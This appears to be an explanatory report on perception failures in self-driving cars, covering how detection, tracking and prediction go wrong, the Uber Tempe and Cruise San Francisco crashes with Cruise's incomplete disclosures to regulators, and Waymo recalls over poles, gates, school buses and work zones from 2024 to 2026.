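# Independent testing and incident reporting for perception failures in self-driving cars

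## What is a perception failure, and when is it dangerous?

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. To drive, the ADS needs a continuously updated description of the car's surroundings: where the road goes, what stands or moves on it, and which space is free. Perception is the part of the system that builds this description from sensor data. A perception failure occurs when the description is wrong, late or missing in a way that matters for driving. Failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path is a perception failure, but missing one on the far side of a high fence is an error that probably doesn't matter.

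In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and other incidents to find their probable cause, and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits companies need to test or deploy self-driving cars in that state.

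Not every car that steers itself counts as self-driving. The usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from an engineers' association, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, sets the levels out by who does which part of the job:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something goes wrong | Conditions |
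|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times and notice any pedestrian the system misses. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as Level 3 or higher. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, classes its system as Level 4, meaning nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

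"Limited" in the last column refers to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the system. A robotaxi's domain might include certain districts of a city and exclude snow. Conditions can also change during a trip, such as when fog forms, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a safety standard should require an acceptably safe response when a car leaves its domain with little warning.

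### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb forty metres ahead of a robotaxi. The car's sensors pick her up first. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that on the company's cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply colour and the text on signs, and radar supplies speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. At this point the data are just pixels, points and echoes, and nothing in them has been identified as a pedestrian.

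Detection comes next. A neural network trained on many labelled examples marks some of those pixels and points as one object and puts a box around it. Classification labels the box, here as "pedestrian". One network often does both at once, but the two can go wrong separately. Tracking then links the box to the boxes from earlier frames, which shows that the object has been moving from right to left at walking pace. Prediction extends that motion forward and puts the pedestrian in the car's lane in about two seconds. This step depends on the label, because pedestrians and cyclists move differently and posts don't move at all. Planning compares the paths open to the car and chooses one, in this case to slow and stop, and the control software applies the brakes.

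The car also has to locate itself. Most robotaxis do this using a detailed stored map, which Waymo treats as another source of information alongside the sensors.

Each step in the chain uses the output of the step before it. The planner's only information about the street is the description it receives, in which a false object has the same form as a real one. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) call perception errors "hallucinations" for this reason. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, they fed six kinds of them to a simulated car.

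### The ways a description can be wrong

The simplest failure is a missed object, where the system doesn't detect something that is there, such as a person. Nascimento and colleagues trace missed objects to networks that generalise poorly beyond their training examples, degraded images, and sensors that are out of sync with one another. They treat blind regions separately. In a blind region, the way a sensor is mounted or something in front of it hides part of the street and everything in it.

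A phantom object is the reverse, a detection box where no such object exists. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates "ghost" detections, which have no person near them, from boxes that are the wrong size or slightly off a real pedestrian. It argues that a false box in the middle of a crowd disrupts driving less than one on an empty road, since the car should be slowing for the crowd anyway.

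In a wrong-class failure, the system detects the object but mislabels it. If it labels the woman as a stationary object, an example from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the planner may choose a manoeuvre that would be sensible only if she could not move.

Heat or a mechanical knock can shift a camera slightly in its mount, so the car misjudges the position of every object that camera detects. For a pedestrian forty metres away, one degree of misalignment causes an error of about 0.7 m, and five degrees causes one of 3.5 m, roughly the width of a lane.

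In a late detection, the description is correct but out of date. Overloaded processors and slow data links cause some delays. In other cases, the object is in view for some time before the network's confidence is high enough for the system to report it.

The last kind is a track lost between frames, and the danger depends heavily on how many frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead only after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds. Losing the track also causes problems after the object is detected again. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds,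 and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. A change of label can also erase an object's history, as it did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### When an error becomes a danger

Perception systems make errors all the time, and most have no consequence. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scored errors in two public driving datasets by the speed the car would lose to a phantom object or the hardest braking it would need after missing a real one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds. Other thresholds would give other percentages, and the paper does not present its scores as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own mistakes.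 Still, a raw count of perception errors is clearly a poor measure of danger, which depends far more on where the object is and how much time is left.

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with firm braking of 7 m/s², that is about 23 m. The car also travels 17.9 m for every second before the brakes act, so a one-second delay increases the total to about 41 m.

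If the woman is exactly 23 m ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops just short of her. If it brakes half a second late, it hits her at about 25 mph. If it brakes a full second late, it has only 5 m left to brake in and hits her at about 35 mph. A short delay makes a large difference because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and the delay removes those metres. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, on this kind of case, where an object appears from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." At 40 mph, a car travels 1.8 m in 100 milliseconds.

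At 17 mph, the same brakes stop the car in only about 4 m. A Waymo car was travelling at that speed in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries. The board had not determined a cause when it published that preliminary report in March. If the child came into view less than 4 m ahead, no perception system could have prevented the collision at that speed, though a more cautious planner might have made the car go slower past a line of cars outside a school.

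Phantom objects are less dangerous than missed ones, and the main risk is that a following vehicle hits the car when it brakes. Developers still cannot ignore them, because a car that brakes for nothing every few minutes is unusable and sometimes dangerous. A network that reports objects at lower confidence misses fewer pedestrians but detects more that aren't there, so every developer has to choose a balance between the two errors.

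### Hazards in a car with nothing broken

In most of the examples so far, every part may be working as designed. Traditional safety engineering for cars, codified in the ISO 26262 series of standards, deals with faults, such as a failed processor or a bug in the code. A camera network that was never trained on pedestrians in dinosaur costumes has no fault in this sense. A second ISO standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this type, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

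The standard divides such a hazard into two parts. The first is a "functional insufficiency", a weakness in the system. Either the specification left something out, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology has a limit, such as the range of a sensor. The second is a "triggering condition", the circumstance that exposes the weakness. A car can have the weakness for years before the triggering condition occurs. The software company itemis points out that adding a second camera of the same type only duplicates the weakness of the first. A different kind of sensor may help.

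ISO 21448 then sorts the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Known safe scenarios need only confirmation, and unknown safe ones do no harm. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's requirements for the two hazardous areas. When a scenario is known to be hazardous, the developer must change the system until the probability of harm is acceptable. The developer cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios, so they must show by statistical testing that the risk from those scenarios is low enough. They must also set up a process for monitoring cars in service, since some of these scenarios will appear only there.

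The areas measure the number of scenarios, which Reichenbächer and colleagues stress is different from risk. One unknown scenario that occurs every school morning can add more risk than a thousand that each occur once a decade. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* raises the more basic objection that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they put the car on the road. This is a strong assumption for a system that drives on public streets among children, roadworks and school buses.

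### Was it perception at all?

A bystander can see what the car does but can't tell which part of its system failed. When a robotaxi drives past a school bus with its red lights flashing, the perception system may have missed the lights, or it may have detected them correctly and the planner applied the rule wrongly. The public record of Waymo's recalls includes several mixtures of perception and planning failures.

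In 2024 a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo said such a crash required three conditions: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, perception gave the pole a low "damage score", and the pole lay in the car's intended path. In the blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a safety researcher guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the same alley without trouble. Mapping, perception and planning all contributed to the crash, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it.

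Sometimes even the company does not specify whether a failure was in perception or planning. Waymo recalled software in July 2026 because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which is a perception failure.

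The school bus cases are harder still. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped buses, it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the sensors for detecting people "remained fully functional". A car can therefore break the law around a school bus while still detecting every child. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that did stop for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. A person gave the wrong answer, but the car would hardly have needed it if its own perception had settled the question. Chen reported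 in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) that NHTSA was examining in November 2026 whether the 2025 recall had worked.

A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. An investigator who has the stored data can at least check, for example, whether the system had put a box around a pedestrian three seconds before impact and what label the box carried. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of modular design.

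Newer systems may not produce a list of detected objects. In an end-to-end system, developers train one neural network to go from sensor data to a driving decision, and the purest form has no such list. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an early example that takes in a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left", and outputs an action. Any information the network has about a pedestrian is spread over thousands of internal numbers. Other designs add object detection or a map of occupied space as a side task, which gives an investigator something to read. This output is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network can detect a pedestrian correctly in its side output while the part that steers makes little use of that information.

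Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, though Axios noted that the standards Waymo favours also suit a company with its head start. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its current design, which is a hybrid. One component fuses the sensor data into explicit objects and "embeddings", long strings of numbers that only the network can use. A second component predicts and plans from both, so even Waymo's planner receives more than a list of objects. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it.

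For a pure end-to-end car, an investigator has to infer the perception failure from the car's behaviour. One way is to replay the recorded scene through the network twice, once unchanged and once with the pedestrian edited out. If the network chooses the same path both times, the pedestrian did not affect its choice, but the test doesn't show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and gave her no weight.

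## What went wrong in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023?

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Both cars ran modular software and stored much of each module's output, so investigators could look up how the car had labelled the pedestrian at a given moment.

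### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's ADS was driving itself north at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman, whom KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg, was crossing from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's stored data:

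| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
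| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | No change | Safety driver takes the wheel |

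The car lost a little speed from 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because it had a right turn coming up.

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. The failure was in how the system labelled her and how the prediction software used those labels.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, and because a single position gives no speed or direction, it predicted that the object would stay still. If the object was labelled a vehicle or bicycle and kept that label at the next reading, the software had a history again, but it used the goal as well and predicted travel along the left lane. Objects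 labelled "other" had no goal and were always treated as stationary. The software therefore switched between two wrong predictions, and neither put Herzberg in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, even though her recorded positions, taken together, showed her moving steadily from left to right across the road.

Even if Uber's software had applied the correct label, "pedestrian," it might not have predicted the crossing. The software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed "pedestrian" long enough for the software to measure that movement.

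### The braking delay and the missing backups

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking force that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held off braking for one second. During that second it could check that the hazard was real, or the safety driver could take over, although no alert told the driver to do so. Uber chose this design because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the second was up, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If braking could only soften the impact, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

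Removing the delay alone would have changed little. Braking force could build up at only 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming the pedestrian stays in the car's path, suggests that immediate braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, 20 m/s³, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. The car had a much better chance of avoiding the crash in the four seconds before it recognised the emergency, when it had ample room to stop but did not correctly predict the pedestrian's path.

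The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so this is a best case. But in a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

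The safety driver had a television show streaming on her phone, and the inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also noted that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash.

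### What Uber could have found by testing

Uber could have found nearly all of this beforehand, but more driving alone would not have been enough. Its cars had already covered that route about 50,000 times. Its records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 pointed to a weakness with pedestrians.

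A track test would have been more informative. Uber already trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalking pedestrians, so it knew about the hazard and had the equipment. It could have added a bicycle and tested the ADS against the same dummies at night at 45 mph. Such a test might not have reproduced the exact sequence of labels in Tempe, but the loss of tracking history didn't depend on that sequence. An engineer could have exposed the loss in simulation by changing a walking pedestrian's label and checking the predicted path.

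Uber already knew about the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo braking because it had chosen both. A test could have measured how they combined with a late prediction. Uber also had video of its safety drivers but rarely watched it. The few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, which should have prompted it to watch more.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber then simulated the Tempe scene with a version from September 2018. In the simulation, the software identified the pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. Uber's engineers already knew which scene to fix, so the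 result is weak evidence about other scenes, but it does show that the company had the tools to run this kind of test.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

After its crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in the state.

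At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane while the car was still approaching and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan's driver later fled. Up to the impact, the Cruise car had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision between them. But its planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own, and did not allow for what might happen if the Nissan hit her.

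The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof and then threw her to the right. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before contact. The system detected that something was in the space ahead and started to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before contact, which slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

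Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian either. A driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and over a second more to stop, and the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent's argument that contact may have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted to the first collision is less convincing, because Exponent also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The car therefore had about two seconds after the first collision in which to start braking, but it sped up slightly during that time.

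### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on the type of object and which part of the car was hit. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane.

The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar units that supplied this information, and only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, so the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had struck her. The lost label did not contribute to this error, because Cruise treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable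 person.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact and stayed still for less than a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, so even the pull-over manoeuvre should have ended there. But the stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car set off again with the pedestrian underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

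The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the car's left wide-angle camera the whole time. The system detected her legs briefly but never labelled or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software registered as a vehicle fault that required an immediate stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Without an order to stop immediately, Cruise's cars could continue for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over, according to Quinn Emanuel's account. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

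### What Cruise showed and told officials

Cruise learned about the dragging quickly. At 3.45 the next morning, its director of systems integrity reported in an internal chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered it. Staff received the full 45-second video, from nine cameras, at 6.28 a.m. Before a call with NHTSA, a company lawyer described the movement as the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes taken at the time.

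Cruise nevertheless decided to play the video and wait for questions. The reports in Cruise's filing allow a fairly full account of what each audience got on 3 October:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA | Full video, with interruptions; Cruise sent the file that afternoon | No |
| California DMV | Probably an attempt at the full video, over a poor connection; Cruise sent the file ten days later | No |
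| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times | Yes, after officials saw it for themselves |
| CPUC | Nothing; Cruise employees say the agency declined an offer | No |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the dragging | No |

During the NHTSA call, someone said that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible response. Participants disagree about whether the speaker was the Cruise engineer or an official, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done this.

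Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, since internet connections played no part in them. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, which a paralegal had drafted, and out of its ten-day update, which said there was nothing new. The company included it only in the 30-day report, after GM had urged a closer review. Cruise's press office also falsely told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and kept saying so into the afternoon of 3 October, when the company's senior staff already knew otherwise. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a *Forbes* article on 6 October, which relied on a local politician.

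Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video on the first day and showed it to three city departments, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But the firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, and it could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

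### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that one of the DMV's stated grounds was the company's failure to disclose the dragging. The DMV had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, but the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. The investigation covered four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media, and was followed by a recall.

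On 1 December, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2024) reported in late January that the company faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating by then. The commercial damage already far exceeded the possible fine. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt had resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs, and Cruise had cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its employees.

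### Before the impact and after it

In Tempe, the decisive failure came before the impact, when Uber's software kept changing its label for Herzberg and so kept erasing the evidence that she was walking into the car's lane. In San Francisco, the worst of the software's failures came after the impact, when the Cruise car lost track of where the pedestrian was and drove off with her underneath. A test programme built around avoiding collisions might have caught the Uber failure, but it would have missed the Cruise one unless it also covered what the car does after hitting a person.

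In both cases, video alone would have given the wrong explanation or none. The Tempe recordings show Herzberg emerging from the dark about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found much better visibility, and the car's data showed that its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The San Francisco video shows the car moving off again, but only Cruise's internal data recorded the reasons, which were a mapping error and the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact.

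Uber gave its data to federal investigators, who published the timeline. Cruise paid a consultancy, Exponent, which said it could not guarantee that the data Cruise provided was accurate or complete. Cruise then blacked out much of the technical detail in the public version of Exponent's report, including most of the frame-by-frame analysis of the seconds around the impact, to protect confidential business information.

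## Who noticed the failures of 2024 to 2026 first?

Uber and Cruise both knew within minutes that their cars had hit someone. Most of the failures that became public between 2024 and 2026 hurt nobody, and some involved no collision. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus continues its trip, and the failure is discovered only if somebody is watching or the company looks for it in its own data.

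| Failure | First known event | Who noticed first | When the regulator acted | When the recall came | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility pole | May 2024 | Waymo, after its car crashed | Inquiry into Waymo already open | June 2024 | No repeat known |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 2022 | Waymo knew of the crashes; NHTSA asked about the pattern | May 2024 | May 2025 | NHTSA closed its inquiry in July 2025 |
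| Waymo, stopped school buses | August 2025 in Austin, perhaps May in Atlanta | School districts, in Austin through cameras on the buses | October 2025 | December 2025 | In doubt; most incidents NHTSA counted came afterwards |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | April 2026 | Not public | June 2026, on receiving the recall | June 2026 | Not known |
| Waymo, flooded roads | April 2026 | Apparently Waymo | May 2026, on receiving the recall | May 2026 | Not known |
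| Avride, lane changes and obstacles | By December 2025 | Not public; NHTSA identified 16 crashes | May 2026 | August 2026 | Not known |
| Tesla driver assistance, poor visibility | By November 2023 | Not public; crash reports reached NHTSA | October 2024 | None by March 2026 | No recall to judge |

The company is usually the first to learn of a collision, because the car records the impact. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent its formal crash report five days later. If a failure doesn't cause a collision, the company has to know what to search for to find it, and an outsider with a camera may notice it first.

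### The failures missing from the table

Every row in the table is a failure that got past the developer's tests. If a Waymo engineer finds in simulation that a new release drives through roadworks, and fixes the fault before the release reaches any car, there is no recall and nobody outside the company hears about it. Suppose one developer's tests catch 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults and another's catch 10 of 20. Each lets ten through, so the two would look the same in the table. Neither the table nor a count of recalls can therefore measure how good internal testing is.

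The column on who noticed first is also biased, because outsiders mostly find failures where they already had a reason to look. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing them illegally, so the city was an unusually good place to catch this failure, whereas a chain across a car park entrance has no such camera. In addition, for several rows, the main account of how the company responded is its own recall report.

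### The pole, the gates and the chains

In May 2024, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a utility pole in Phoenix, and Waymo recalled the software the next month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) attributes that recall to the car's "detection response" to poles, although Waymo also blamed the map and the planned path.

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. The agency wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that it had opened the inquiry after 22 reports of unexpected driving that led to crashes and possible traffic violations, and that it had since found more. Some of those cars had hit gates and chains. Waymo later told NHTSA that it knew of 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone.

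Waymo had corrected the software by the end of 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall often formally records a repair the company has already made, since it owns the cars and can update them remotely. NHTSA closed its inquiry that July, which is a reasonable sign that the fix held, though weaker evidence than a test with an actual chain.

The cause of the gate and chain collisions is still unclear from Waymo's public description of the recall. The sensors may have missed a thin chain, the software may have detected it and classed it as harmless, or the planner may have misjudged the space.

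### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (MPR News, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), this happened on 22 September. The car, which had no safety driver, came out of a side street on the right of the bus, where children were getting off, and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the front of the bus, turned left across its path and drove away along its whole left side, passing both the arm that keeps children from walking close in front of the bus and the stop arm.

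NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and recorded that media reports had prompted it. By then, the agency had counted one incident reported by an outside source and none reported by the manufacturer. It suspected there were others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district had other incidents on video. The stop-arm cameras on its buses, which it used to ticket motorists, had been recording Waymo cars since the first week of the school year in August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses had cameras. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations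 since May 2025, although a later Reuters story gave six.

Waymo's account begins later. Its recall report to NHTSA dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo said it found this event through "field monitoring". It is unclear whether this is the incident in the Atlanta video, because the dates match but the report gives no location, and the car in Atlanta stopped rather than just slowing.

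Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. A car waiting for a school bus could then be wrongly classified as blocking it and drive on to get out of the way. This is a failure of prediction and planning, and nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that the cars failed to detect the bus.

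Waymo's explanation does not fully fit the dates, however. Waymo said the problem appeared only with the August release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release cannot explain any violation in Atlanta in May, and it probably doesn't explain those in Austin's first week of school. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some violations may not have led to citations, but the cars may also have been passing buses for more than one reason.

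### The recall of December 2025

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company sent out the fix between 5 and 17 November. It also wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to say that updates were in place.

Austin ISD replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after that reassurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". This was slightly premature, because some of the five cars may still have been running the old software. But Waymo was largely responsible for the misunderstanding, because it had told the district that the fix was in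 place on the first day of a rollout that took nearly two weeks.

The letter demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped or would stop operating at those times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall.

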